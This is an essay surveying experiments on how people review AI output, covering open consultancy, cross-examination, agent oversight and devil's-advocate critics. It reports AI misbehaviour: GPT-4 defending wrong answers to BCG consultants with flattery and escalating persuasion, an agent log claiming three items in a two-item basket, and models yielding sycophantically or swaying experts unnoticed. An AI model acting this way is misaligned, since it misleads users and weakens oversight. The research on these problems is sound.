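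Another experiment in IFAC's summary has a similar limit. In a simulated negotiation with a client, auditors who showed more scepticism were more conservative and held their position more firmly. The researchers did not assign auditors to be sceptical but classified them by their behaviour in the negotiation, such as whether they pointed out insufficient evidence. Firmness is useful if the auditor is right, but it makes a reviewer who has raised a false alarm harder to correct.

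Nolder and Kadous (2018), in *Grounding the Professional Skepticism Construct in Mindset and Attitude Theory*, place Quadackers and colleagues among the researchers who treat scepticism as a personal characteristic. The auditing study therefore supports choosing people who already doubt, if an organisation needs more doubt. Like the study of emissions data, it leaves open whether telling the others to doubt would have a similar effect.

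Auditors also doubt accounts because a manager may have a motive to mislead, so a false statement in one part makes the rest more suspect. This reasoning does not carry over easily to AI, where an error in one figure may be only weak evidence that the next is wrong, especially if the errors have different causes.

### Attempts to make reviewers more critical

No published experiment seems to have tested the sceptical instruction itself by giving it to only some reviewers of an AI's output. The emissions task would suit such a test well, since the researchers would only have to add a sentence to half of the participants' instructions.

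*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the other methods researchers have tried for reducing over-reliance into those that get people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help people understand how reliable the AI is. Adversarial review belongs mainly to the first group. It directs reviewers to look for faults but doesn't give them the AI's error rate, which they need to choose a sensible criterion.

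*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) has the design closest to a test of adversarial review. It tested cognitive forcing functions, which are features that make people stop and think before they accept an AI's answer. Participants judged an AI's plans and drafts in a writing task. Only some drafts contained errors, so the researchers could count missed errors and wrongly rejected drafts separately. One feature, called Assumptions, was associated with more accurate feedback, but the advantage was not uniform after the researchers accounted for differences between participants. The scoring suits a test of adversarial review, but building a feature into a writing tool differs from instructing reviewers to find fault.

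*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists experiments on AI errors according to whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance. The distinction is useful because an instruction could change one without the others. A reviewer might doubt a figure without looking it up, or look it up and still use the AI's version. The experiments varied, among other things, the AI's explanations, a chatbot's politeness and descriptions of the situations in which the AI tends to fail. Those descriptions come closest to telling a reviewer which outputs to attack, and they might raise sensitivity more than a general warning would because they direct suspicion to the outputs most likely to be wrong.

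*To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested a more direct way to build a critical mindset, a debugging exercise meant to teach participants the AI system's weaknesses so that they would rely on it only when they should. Instead, they relied on it less, and they generally underestimated its performance and believed that they could do better themselves. The researchers suspect that the exercise gave people a bad first impression of the system. Three wrong figures at the start had no such effect on Beck and colleagues' participants, perhaps because nobody had pointed out the errors to them. The task in the debugging study was difficult and the participants were crowdworkers, some of whom may have lacked the patience to learn when the system was reliable, so professionals might respond differently. But the result is a reason to include correct outputs in any training for adversarial reviewers, since people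 who practise only on an AI's failures may come to expect it to fail every time.

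## Researching an AI's answer in order to check it

The reviewers in the previous section usually had the evidence in front of them, in a table, a checklist or a video. Someone who asks a chatbot a legal or medical question often has only the answer, and must look elsewhere to check it. Recchia and colleagues tested how well people do this when they have time and access to the internet. After researching the AI's answers, participants were more confident in them, even the wrong ones, and were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer.

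### Twenty minutes on each question

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each worked through 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. One Lojban question asked which of two sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The sentences were identical except that one used the word *klaku* and the other *krixa*.

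Participants first moved a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was. They then read an answer from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, with its reasoning, and moved the slider again. In the Lojban example, GPT-4 chose *klaku* on the grounds that *krixa* means "scream". Finally, participants researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave their last estimate. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, and the researchers told participants that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time".

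Researching an AI's answer in order to check it is a form of open consultancy, in which a person judges a question after one AI model has argued for the answer it prefers. Many earlier experiments instead told the AI which answer to defend, and that answer was wrong half the time. A person who trusted the AI therefore scored about 50%, which made it easy for other review methods to look good. Open consultancy is closer to ordinary chatbot use and sets a harder standard, because trusting a model that is usually right already earns a good score. A reviewer can improve on that score only by rejecting more wrong answers than correct ones.

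Half of the participants also received guidance from GPT-4, which listed six questions to research and noted the priority of each. The researchers separately recruited ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer. Their results are in the extended version of the paper.

| | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting GPT-4's answer every time | 75% | – |
| GPT-4's answer, then research | 74% | 4 points |
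| GPT-4's answer and guidance, then research | 73% | 6 points |
| Research only (10 people) | 73% | 12 points |

The difference between the groups with and without guidance could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). Neither group did better than accepting all of GPT-4's answers, which would have given 36 correct answers out of 48. Participants without guidance averaged about 35.5, so they rejected slightly more than one of GPT-4's correct answers for every mistake they caught.

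That result is poor if a missed error and a false alarm do equal harm, but it could be good if a missed error does more. Suppose a reviewer on average catches 3 of the 12 wrong answers and rejects 3.5 of the 36 right ones. If a missed error does five times as much harm as a false alarm, catching the errors prevents 15 units of harm, while the false alarms cause 3.5.

The scores of the ten people who worked without AI varied much more than the others'. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing GPT-4's answer may have moved people's scores closer to GPT-4's, which would help weak participants and hold back strong ones. Ten people are too few to establish this, and the researchers recruited them separately, but the possibility matters to a company whose best reviewers are more accurate than its AI model.

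### Why confidence rose in wrong answers

Participants moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so they had some ability to tell the difference. But their confidence in its wrong answers still rose after they read them, and rose again after they researched them. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. They suggest that people became more confident in GPT-4's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims.

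Participants' explanations suggest that some made the same mistake in a second way, by treating a failure to find a contradiction as support. One participant, who had become more confident in a wrong answer, reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and felt that they could have given it a probability of 100%. Another found the legal material hard to understand and leaned towards the AI's answer because they thought AI is usually correct.

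Finding no contradiction is stronger evidence that an answer is right when the search was more likely to expose a mistake. Suppose a reviewer begins 75% confident in an answer, and her searches never turn up a contradiction when the answer is right. If they would expose 90% of wrong answers, finding no contradiction should raise her confidence to 97%. If they would expose only 30%, her confidence should rise to 81%. A layperson who spends 20 minutes researching a question about surgery is probably closer to the second case, so 100% confidence is far too high.

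Some increase in confidence is therefore reasonable in any single case, but average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall. In the example with weak searches, the reviewer finds a contradiction for 30% of the wrong answers and drops her confidence in those to zero. She is then 81% confident in the rest, so her average confidence in wrong answers falls from 75% to 57%. Recchia's participants became more confident in wrong answers on average, which suggests that they misjudged what their searches had shown.

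Confirmation bias is one plausible reason for this misjudgment. Another is that the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong were deceptive, with web pages that seemed to favour the wrong answer whatever the reader believed beforehand. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show some people GPT-4's wrong answer and others the right one, and compare what both groups concluded from the same research.

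The research roughly doubled the odds that people gave to the correct answer. But GPT-4 was right on three questions out of four, so people could have shown this kind of improvement without any useful checking, merely by becoming more confident in everything it had told them.

What people searched for probably mattered as well. According to the extended version, the first 67 participants had to use any spare time to verify specific claims in GPT-4's answer. This is a natural instruction, but a wrong answer can contain many true claims. In the Lojban example, GPT-4 began by translating the words for "At the funeral, I". Both possible answers contain those words, so confirming the translation doesn't help determine which answer is right. The useful thing to check was the difference between *klaku* and *krixa*.

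A manager who looks up claims from the cargo-bike report has the same problem. She may confirm that Spanish cities are building cycle lanes and that fuel prices have risen, and feel reassured, though both would still be true if the market were too small. An adversarial reviewer would search for evidence he would expect to find if the recommendation were wrong, such as failed competitors or unsold stock. Recchia's participants were not told to do this, so the experiment shows a weakness of standard review but does not show that adversarial review would fix it.

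The last 39 participants still became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, even though they could earn an extra $15 for every correct answer. A bonus gives people a reason to search harder, but they may still not know what to look for.

### Why the guidance did not help

GPT-4's guidance was meant to tell people what to look for. To find out whether it could have worked, the researchers asked experts to examine the guidance for the twelve questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly. The experts judged only 39% of the suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, and only 55% of those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority. The share judged useful varied by subject, from 10 out of 18 for surgery to 4 out of 18 for Lojban.

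Each set of guidance contained at least one useful suggestion, but a layperson could not easily pick it out. In the funeral example, two of the six suggestions concerned phrases that appeared in both answers. Participants who worked through every suggestion could spend much of their 20 minutes on points that made no difference, and then feel they had checked the answer thoroughly. Recchia and colleagues add that the guidance gave people more to think about and may have led them to follow it mechanically.

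In an exploratory analysis, the guidance made people move less far towards GPT-4's answer when it was right, but made no difference when it was wrong. Any method that gives reviewers more reasons to doubt, including an instruction to attack the output, could also weaken their trust in good answers without protecting them from bad ones.

Among the first 67 participants, those with guidance were significantly less accurate (72% compared with 74%). Among the last 39, there was no significant difference (75% and 74%). The researchers had changed the pay and several instructions before the second group took part, but that group was small, so it is unclear whether any of the changes removed the disadvantage.

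It may also have mattered that the guidance on checking GPT-4's work came from GPT-4 itself. If a model's answer leaves out an exception to a legal rule, its list of what to verify may leave out the same exception. Guidance from an expert or a different model might have worked better.

### Questioning the AI instead of searching

Before the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues tried letting people question the AI directly. They gave 192 people four questions each and a chat with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and asked them not to use the internet. Three of the model's four answers were right. The instructions recommended cross-examining the model, for example by clearing the conversation and asking the same thing in a different way, because the model tended to stick to a mistake within one conversation.

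Participants were right 71% of the time, less often than the model (75%). They reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong, a hit rate of 38%. Their overall accuracy implies that they rejected about 18% of its correct answers. Those rates give a sensitivity of about 0.6, meaning participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a criterion of about 0.6, meaning they were also reluctant to reject answers.

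Even the 38% overstates how well they did. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model gave the right answer during the chat, so participants only had to believe it. In another 12, they had apparently entered the opposite of what they meant, broken the rules, known the answer already or learned nothing useful. In the other 40, they had caught the model in a contradiction, worked out the answer from its responses, or both. Cross-examination can therefore work, but looking for contradictions would not expose a false answer that is consistent with the model's other responses.

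Half of the participants also read an argument from the model for each of the two answers before the chat. They scored 73% and the others scored 69%, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved on their first guesses. An exploratory analysis found that reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong. This is the paper's most encouraging result for adversarial review, because one of the two arguments opposed the model's preferred answer.

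The poor overall results conflicted with a well-known 2022 experiment, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with an AI model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model could alone. They suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and checked whether people who questioned the model more did better.

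On questions of factual knowledge, people sent more messages when they ended up with a wrong answer (5.6 on average) than when they ended up with the right one (4.5). In a repeat with a stronger model, the averages were 5.8 and 3.6. Accuracy in the original experiment was highest when people sent no messages. Recchia and colleagues infer that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. This strategy would be more accurate than the person or the model alone, because each knows things the other does not, but it involves no skill at finding mistakes. Its advantage would shrink as models learned more of what people know.

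The transcripts fit this explanation but don't prove it. Hard questions probably led to both longer chats and more wrong answers, so the correlation doesn't show that questioning the model did any harm. On a second task, which asked about long stories that people had no time to read in full, chat length had no clear relation to accuracy. People could not already know those answers, so prior knowledge can't explain their success on that task.

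Recchia and colleagues' two experiments used old models and mostly lay reviewers, and each question had only two possible answers. The researchers say the results provide little evidence about stronger methods or expert judges. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes on the same questions, but the mistakes it did make might be harder to find.

### Three studies of newer systems

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a newer model. More than 420 people answered questions that tested knowledge, fact-finding, reading and the detection of deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 69% correctly, while the people's majority answer was correct for 50%. Choosing between the two answers based on each one's confidence raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, too little for a study of this size to distinguish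 from chance.

Choosing between the AI's answers and the people's could have gained little, because the AI was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of the questions. A perfect choice every time would have scored about 78%. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to its mistakes, and on the deception questions it was no better than chance. A company that sends reviewers only the outputs its AI is unsure about may therefore leave many errors unexamined.

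Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on the questions where its confidence was lowest. Human accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the AI's own. It rose by 17 points on questions where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5 points where it was wrong. People tended to favour whichever answer came first, even when the second was correct. Showing an alternative may therefore do little good if people see it as secondary.

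Another method split each question into smaller ones and asked people to answer those the AI was unsure of. This helped with reading and fact-finding but not at all with detecting deception. For example, given a conversation about gardening, the AI would write questions about gardening but none about whether one of the speakers was behaving suspiciously. A reviewer who lets an AI model decide what to check may never check what matters, which is similar to the problem with GPT-4's guidance.

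Checking becomes harder still when an AI agent does a task in many steps. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three 12-person studies with an agent that uses a web browser. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong result, even though a person was supervising the agent. In another task, a participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed this, although the basket contained only two.

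The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. These estimates are rough because the study had 12 participants, but in Recchia's experiment, too, a sensible series of steps reassured people even though a single wrong step could make the result wrong.

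Reviewers did much better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, where 66 law students checked debt-collection cases against seven legal requirements. Students who saw an AI system's recommendations were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about a quarter faster than those who did not. They also caught most of the system's mistakes.

The clearest evidence that students judged better with the AI comes from the date of the debtor's last payment, the requirement that cases failed most often. Students with the AI flagged 97% of the defective cases, and those without it flagged 91%. The paper's figures imply that the AI group also had a lower false-alarm rate, about 14% compared with 24%. If students with the AI had only been more suspicious, both rates would have been higher. Instead, their sensitivity (d′) was about 3.0, compared with 2.0 for students without the AI.

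Several features of the task made checking possible. The answer was usually somewhere in the case file, which averaged 55 pages, and the system linked each recommendation to a quotation or table highlighted on the original page. A student could check a payment date by clicking the link and reading one line instead of searching the file. The system showed only quotations it had found in the file, so none could be made up. A similar link in the cargo-bike report could have taken the analyst straight to a page headed "Europe".

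The students also had a checklist of what each case had to contain, so they could notice when something was missing. Grunde-McLaughlin's participants had no such list in the existing display, and an agent's log records what the agent did but not what it failed to look for. The students also had 80 minutes of training with examples of acceptable and unacceptable cases, whereas Recchia's freelancers had to learn enough law or Lojban to recognise the right answer.

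Both groups of students had the checklist and training, so these cannot explain why the students with the AI did better, but they may explain why both groups did well. The students without AI rejected 73% of the cases with the most serious defects, whereas the court had rejected none of the six such cases in a sample of 92. The students also had up to ten minutes per case, compared with about four for court staff, which probably helped.

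Even here, review added little to the AI's accuracy. The students who used the system beat it by one to three points on six of the seven requirements and did slightly worse on the other. Their overall advantage was not statistically significant. Easy access to the evidence seems to have made people better reviewers, but it is less clear that it made them much more accurate than the system.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

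If an AI's answer distorts the research that follows, an obvious remedy is to have people reach their own conclusion first. This is one form of the cognitive forcing mentioned in the previous section. A 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, cited by Xu and colleagues, reported that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance. But over-reliance also falls when people merely become more suspicious.

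Recchia's participants gave an estimate before they saw GPT-4's answer, and they still became too confident in its mistakes. This is only weak evidence against the remedy, because everyone followed the same order and the experiment could not measure the effect of that order. The first estimates were also little better than guesses, with only 55% correct in the preliminary experiment. Someone who has guessed has no findings to defend when the AI disagrees.

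A reviewer's judgment is more useful if she researches the question first. Suppose an AI model answers 75 out of 100 questions correctly, and a reviewer who researches all 100 without seeing its answers is right 73% of the time, like the ten people who worked without AI. If her mistakes are unrelated to the model's, she will disagree with it on about 38 questions, including 18 of its 25 errors. A reviewer who guesses and is right 55% of the time will disagree with it on about 48 questions, including only 14 of the errors.

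The reviewer should not overrule the model every time they disagree, because the model will be right in slightly more than half of those cases. She can use the disagreements to decide what to recheck, and compare the model's answers with what she found before it could influence her. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because people often get the same questions wrong as models do.

Experts may gain more than laypeople from this order. In Dong and colleagues' study, raters who scored each teaching video before seeing the AI's scores seldom moved towards its planted errors, but no comparison group saw the AI's scores first. Xu and colleagues' result can't settle the matter because their paper is inconsistent about whether participants saw the AI's answers. It attributes the success of its smaller questions partly to people not having seen the answers, but its description of the method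 says that they did.

Researching everything first also uses up much of the time the AI was meant to save. A quicker approach is to delay only the AI's conclusion. The instructions for Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment included a tip from people who had done similar tasks. They had asked the model for facts and definitions before asking for its answer, and felt that this kept them from being primed to believe a false answer, though nobody measured whether it did.

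## Consultants who pushed back on GPT-4

A reviewer who doubts an AI's answer can also challenge it in the chat. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Randazzo, Joshi, Kellogg and colleagues studied consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) who did this with GPT-4. The harder the consultants pushed, the harder the model defended its original answer. Other experiments have found the opposite problem, with AI models giving up correct answers when someone merely questions them.

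### Three ways to challenge and three kinds of reply

Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes how the consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. They had financial data and interview notes. The researchers had chosen a problem they expected to be too hard for the model. They logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

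Consultants challenged the model by checking its facts, pointing out inconsistencies and disagreeing with it. A reviewer of the cargo-bike report might ask where the market-size figure came from, note that two pages give different growth rates, or argue that Portugal would be a better market.

GPT-4's replies escalated in a fairly regular order. It first added statistics and other information that supported its conclusion. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered the consultant and gave assurances that it was trying hard and being open, but kept its conclusion. After further questions, it used a wider mix of appeals to its own credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the consultant.

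Some of these replies looked like concessions. One began "You are correct in your assessment", which the researchers treat as an appeal to emotion because it affirms the user. Another read, "I apologize for the confusion — it seems you did not provide any financial data", which they count as shifting responsibility. But that reply was correct and useful if the consultant had forgotten to paste in the data, so whether it was a tactic depends on the rest of the conversation.

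Accounts of the study differ on its size. Walsh reports 72 consultants, as do Ferrazzi and Smith in *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*. A newsletter from the training company Skills4Good AI, *is ai persuasion bombing you*, reports 244 consultants and 132 attempts to validate the model's work. Both counts could be right if 244 people did the task and 72 of them challenged the model. The 4,339 prompts would then average about 18 per person, which is more plausible than 60 each from 72 people.

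If that is right, only about 30% of the consultants challenged GPT-4, on average fewer than twice each. Few conversations could then have gone through all three stages, unless the researchers counted a series of messages as one attempt.

### Whether the replies were persuasion, and whether they worked

Many of the consultants' messages asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its suggestions. A model that responds with more supporting data is doing what the user asked. Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, similarly objects that the model imitated how people respond when told to validate an answer, and that a business student might also defend an analysis against a professor.

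The objection is weaker where GPT-4 supplied material that nobody had requested. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, a summary of the researchers' article, mentions large volumes of unrequested data and analyses that could overwhelm users. But GPT-4 might have produced unrequested tables even without being challenged. Researchers could find out how much of this material was a reaction to the challenge by comparing the replies with those to neutral follow-up questions of the same length.

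Downes also doubts that the task had a correct answer. But according to Walsh, GPT-4 pushed its suggestions even when they were wrong, so the researchers evidently had some standard for judging them. Still, GPT-4's firmness was a fault only when its answer was wrong. If a consultant challenged a sound recommendation and GPT-4 defended it with good arguments, it responded as a good colleague would have.

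The study's main weakness as evidence about review is that it describes how the model behaved, not what the consultants did next, which is where the danger lies. Randazzo says that people are persuaded or "beaten down enough" to accept the output. None of these accounts includes data on how many consultants gave in, or on whether those who challenged GPT-4 made worse recommendations than those who didn't. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because the consultants chose whether to challenge the model. Those who did may have been more careful or received worse answers.

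The consultants also used a model from 2023. Lifshitz, one of the researchers, attributes its behaviour to a design that favours "adoption and stickiness". That may be true, but a record of one model's replies can't show how its training produced them or whether newer models reply the same way.

### How far an AI's argument moves experts

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, used a much newer model than GPT-4 to measure how much an AI's argument changes experts' decisions. They recruited 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. Each spent about an hour estimating whether an advice programme had helped farms in a fictitious cooperative, and then recommended expanding or ending the programme. They worked with Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, where Joren and Tamkin work.

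The analysis required four decisions, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For every decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know about the coin flip.

They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. The participants who had already stated a preference are the most relevant to reviewers because they had their own view to defend. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that they switched in 60% of cases when the agent favoured the other option, and in 6% when it favoured theirs. A coin toss decided which option the agent favoured, so the agent's influence probably caused the difference.

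The participants' explanations mostly hid this influence. When justifying their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. A manager who read the explanations would have seen sensible reasons, usually with no sign that they came from the agent.

The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and could have been due to chance. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of participants recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured ending it (p = 0.069). According to Mediafax, the researchers explained that this choice depended more on the numerical results and a preset threshold. People may be harder to sway when they can compare a number with a threshold.

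The trial shows that participants deferred to the agent, but not that they were wrong to, since both options were defensible and switching may have been reasonable. Herdağdelen and colleagues also can't tell whether participants were convinced or just went along. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Nobody told the participants to challenge the agent, and such an instruction might have made them hold out longer.

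### Models that give way

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI model to adopt the user's view even when that view is wrong. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites research by Sharma and colleagues that traced it partly to training, because the people who rate a model's answers tend to reward agreement. This explanation resembles Lifshitz's account of why GPT-4 would not back down. If training a model to please users can lead it either to give in or to keep trying to persuade them, this explanation doesn't help a reviewer predict how the model will respond when she pushes back.

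In an earlier experiment by Laban and colleagues, simply asking models "are you sure?" made them change their answers on 46% of classifications, averaged across ten models and seven tasks, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026). GPT-4 seems to have held its position much more firmly with the consultants, but the tasks were very different. An investment recommendation backed by pages of argument is harder to change than a label.

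The 46% doesn't reveal how much harm the question did, because changing a wrong answer can be an improvement. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore separates two kinds of change:

- *Unsupported yielding* is when a model abandons a correct answer although the user has given it no new information.
- *Rational updating* is when a model corrects a wrong answer after the user has supplied relevant evidence.

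As the paper's title says, suppressing bad changes can impair good ones. A model trained to keep its answer when challenged may ignore a reviewer who has found a real error.

*Not One Belief* tested how models respond to challenges that contain no new information. The challenges made models abandon correct answers, but neither the challenges nor repeating the question led them to fix wrong ones. This is discouraging for reviewers who hope persistent questioning will reveal the truth.

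Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven of the most advanced models. In about 760,000 replays, they presented the same items and initial answers with and without one line of pushback, so that they could attribute any difference to that line. Some lines asserted the opposite answer, and others only questioned the model's answer. The models' ranking by how often they gave way to assertions was almost unrelated to their ranking by how often they gave way to questioning. A company therefore can't choose a reliable model from a single sycophancy score, because the score depends on how the testers worded the challenge.

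The models changed their answers several times more often on questions where they were close to undecided, and those are the answers most worth reconsidering. But in the most affected cases, about half of the total effect came from questions on which the model was certain. Pressure also made the models more likely to answer "no" to yes-or-no questions, so a reviewer who keeps asking "Is this figure right?" may get a "no" that has little to do with the figure.

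On questions with a correct answer, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. Written reasoning may be a useful sign that a model has reconsidered the question, but it isn't proof, because GPT-4 also showed the consultants structured calculations while defending its original answer.

Inc. Russia reports that Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested seven older models with 100 false statements, such as "coffee stunts growth", repeating each up to 50 times in one conversation. ChatGPT 3.5 agreed with 3 of the statements at the start and 18 by the end. Over the whole experiment, it agreed in 12.3% of its replies, compared with 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

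The researchers then replaced repetition with 33 prompts that ranged from calm disagreement to insults. Most models agreed with the false statements less often, and ChatGPT 3.5's rate fell to 2.6%. But DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1% to 22.2%, although some of its replies were sarcastic and may not have been real agreement.

Finally, the researchers showed the models their own replies that had endorsed false statements and asked them to reconsider. Four models corrected every error, and ChatGPT 3.5 corrected 32%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model least likely to agree with a falsehood, corrected none of its four. The researchers warn that four errors are too few to support a conclusion about that model, but the result illustrates how a model that rarely endorses false statements could also fail to correct the ones it does endorse.

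### What a retreat or a defence is worth

How much a reviewer learns from a model's retreat depends on how often it drops wrong answers compared with correct ones. The relation is

odds of an error after a retreat = odds before × (share of wrong answers dropped ÷ share of correct answers dropped)

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer challenges 100 answers, 20 of them wrong. The table compares a model that backs down at random with one that backs down more often when its answer is wrong.

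| | Gives way at random | Gives way more when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers dropped (of 20) | 9 | 12 |
| Correct answers dropped (of 80) | 36 | 24 |
| Share of dropped answers that were wrong | 20% | 33% |
| Share of defended answers that were wrong | 20% | 12.5% |

Challenging the model that gives way at random doesn't help the reviewer find errors, because about 20% of the answers it abandons will be wrong, the same share as among all its answers. The other model is more likely to give way when its answer is wrong, but two out of three retreats still abandon a correct answer. If the reviewer accepted this model's final answers, she would end up with at most 68 correct answers instead of 80.

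Reviewers seldom know these shares for the model they are using. They could estimate them roughly by challenging some answers they already know to be right and some they know to be wrong. Given Huang and Zhang's finding about wording, they would have to word these challenges as they word their real ones. They would also have to repeat the test when the model changes.

### Checking outside the conversation

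Skills4Good AI illustrates the alternative with an invented lawyer, Sofia. An AI tool cites three cases to show that a clause in a commercial contract is enforceable. One doesn't match her memory, so she asks the tool to double-check. It replies with thanks, calls the problem a nuance, and adds three more authorities and a commentary. Sofia then opens the decision she had doubted and finds that it applied only to consumer contracts.

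The company sells training in this kind of checking, and the story isn't evidence of how often the problem occurs. But it does show why the judgment was more useful than the AI's reply, since the reply depended on Sofia's question and the text of the judgment didn't. Similarly, the source of the cargo-bike report's market-size figure covers Europe regardless of how the model responds to a challenge.

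A consultant who asks GPT-4 to justify its answer is sceptical, in the terms of *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, but has not yet verified anything. She may still learn something from the reply, for instance if it names a document she can open, but she doesn't begin checking the answer until she opens it.

Outside research can also mislead people, as it misled Recchia and colleagues' participants, but Sofia looked up the exact point she doubted. Confirming that the three cases existed would not have helped her.

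Randazzo and colleagues recommend checking facts outside the chat. Walsh suggests that companies could also train employees to recognise a model's persuasive tactics, and that employees could ask for neutral, academic replies instead of confident narratives. Another of Walsh's suggestions is that companies could run separate AI models to criticise the first one's output, which other experiments have tested. In the BCG study, researchers observed how GPT-4 replied to consultants, and accounts of the study mention no trial of any of these measures.

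Training people to recognise tactics could easily make them suspicious of good answers, since a model may also apologise when it has found a real mistake or produce more data when it is right.

Asking for a neutral tone should remove some of the flattery, but it may leave the more persuasive part of the reply. Rand and co-authors (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive worked by exploiting their ability to find and present information quickly, but also made their claims less accurate. The subject was politics, and the models were not answering challenges. Still, a dry reply full of figures could be more convincing and less reliable than a friendly one with few.

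Ferrazzi and Smith suggest moving the check to a different session, a second model or a designated person. A fresh session removes the earlier argument from the conversation, so neither the model's previous answer nor the user's irritation can influence the new one. But it gives the model no new knowledge. If GPT-4 misread the financial data the first time, it may misread them again, and a reviewer who sees the same answer twice could mistake the repetition for confirmation.

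## Groups given a devil's advocate against an AI recommendation

A second AI model can criticize the first model's work instead of repeating it. Chiang and colleagues tested this with groups of people predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend. One version of their AI devil's advocate made groups slightly more accurate, but it did not clearly help with the defendants the first model was biased against.

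### A biased AI and four kinds of critic

The researchers recruited participants online and put them in groups of three. Each participant read a defendant's profile, including age, race, criminal record and latest charge, and predicted alone whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. The participants then saw the prediction of an AI model called RiskComp, discussed the case in a text chat and made their final predictions. The majority's prediction counted as the group's decision. The task had eight cases, and 350 people in 120 groups finished it.

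Chiang and colleagues deliberately made RiskComp biased by removing Black defendants with fewer than ten previous offences from its training data. About nine in ten defendants have fewer than ten, so the only Black defendants left in the data had long records. In tests, RiskComp was right 66% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for Black defendants with fewer than ten previous offences. On the cases chosen for the experiment, it was right about 56% of the time on average.

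The devil's advocate was GPT-3.5, which was already dated in 2024. In some groups it argued against RiskComp's prediction, and in others it argued against the majority's initial prediction. It was also either static or interactive. The static version posted three short criticisms at the start and nothing after that. The interactive version checked every message in the chat and challenged the reasoning of anyone who supported the position it opposed.

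### What the advocates changed

The researchers measured each group's accuracy, how often it followed RiskComp when RiskComp was right, and how often it followed RiskComp when RiskComp was wrong. They scored each group relative to the other groups that judged the same cases.

| Devil's advocate | Groups | Difference from groups without one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | – |
| Static, against the AI | 28 | Followed correct recommendations slightly more (p = 0.062) |
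| Interactive, against the AI | 28 | More accurate (p = 0.047) |
| Static, against the majority | 23 | None significant |
| Interactive, against the majority | 17 | None significant |

The gain in accuracy was 0.135 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.269. A prediction is either right or wrong, so its standard deviation can't be much more than 50 percentage points. The gain was therefore at most about 7 percentage points, or roughly half a case out of eight.

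This result may also be due to chance. The study compared groups with each of the four advocates to groups with none on three measures. Among twelve comparisons, one result at this level would be unsurprising even if no advocate had any effect. No advocate significantly reduced how often groups followed RiskComp's wrong recommendations, the mistake that adversarial review most needs to prevent.

Chiang and colleagues suggest that opposing the majority failed because GPT-3.5's arguments were too weak to persuade people, or because the challenge hurt the group's confidence. Another possible reason is that there were only two possible predictions, so when most of the group disagreed with RiskComp, an advocate against the majority had to argue for RiskComp's answer and could talk the group out of a correct rejection. An advocate against the AI had little to say in these cases, because the interactive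 version challenged only messages that agreed with RiskComp.

### Errors that came from the AI's bias

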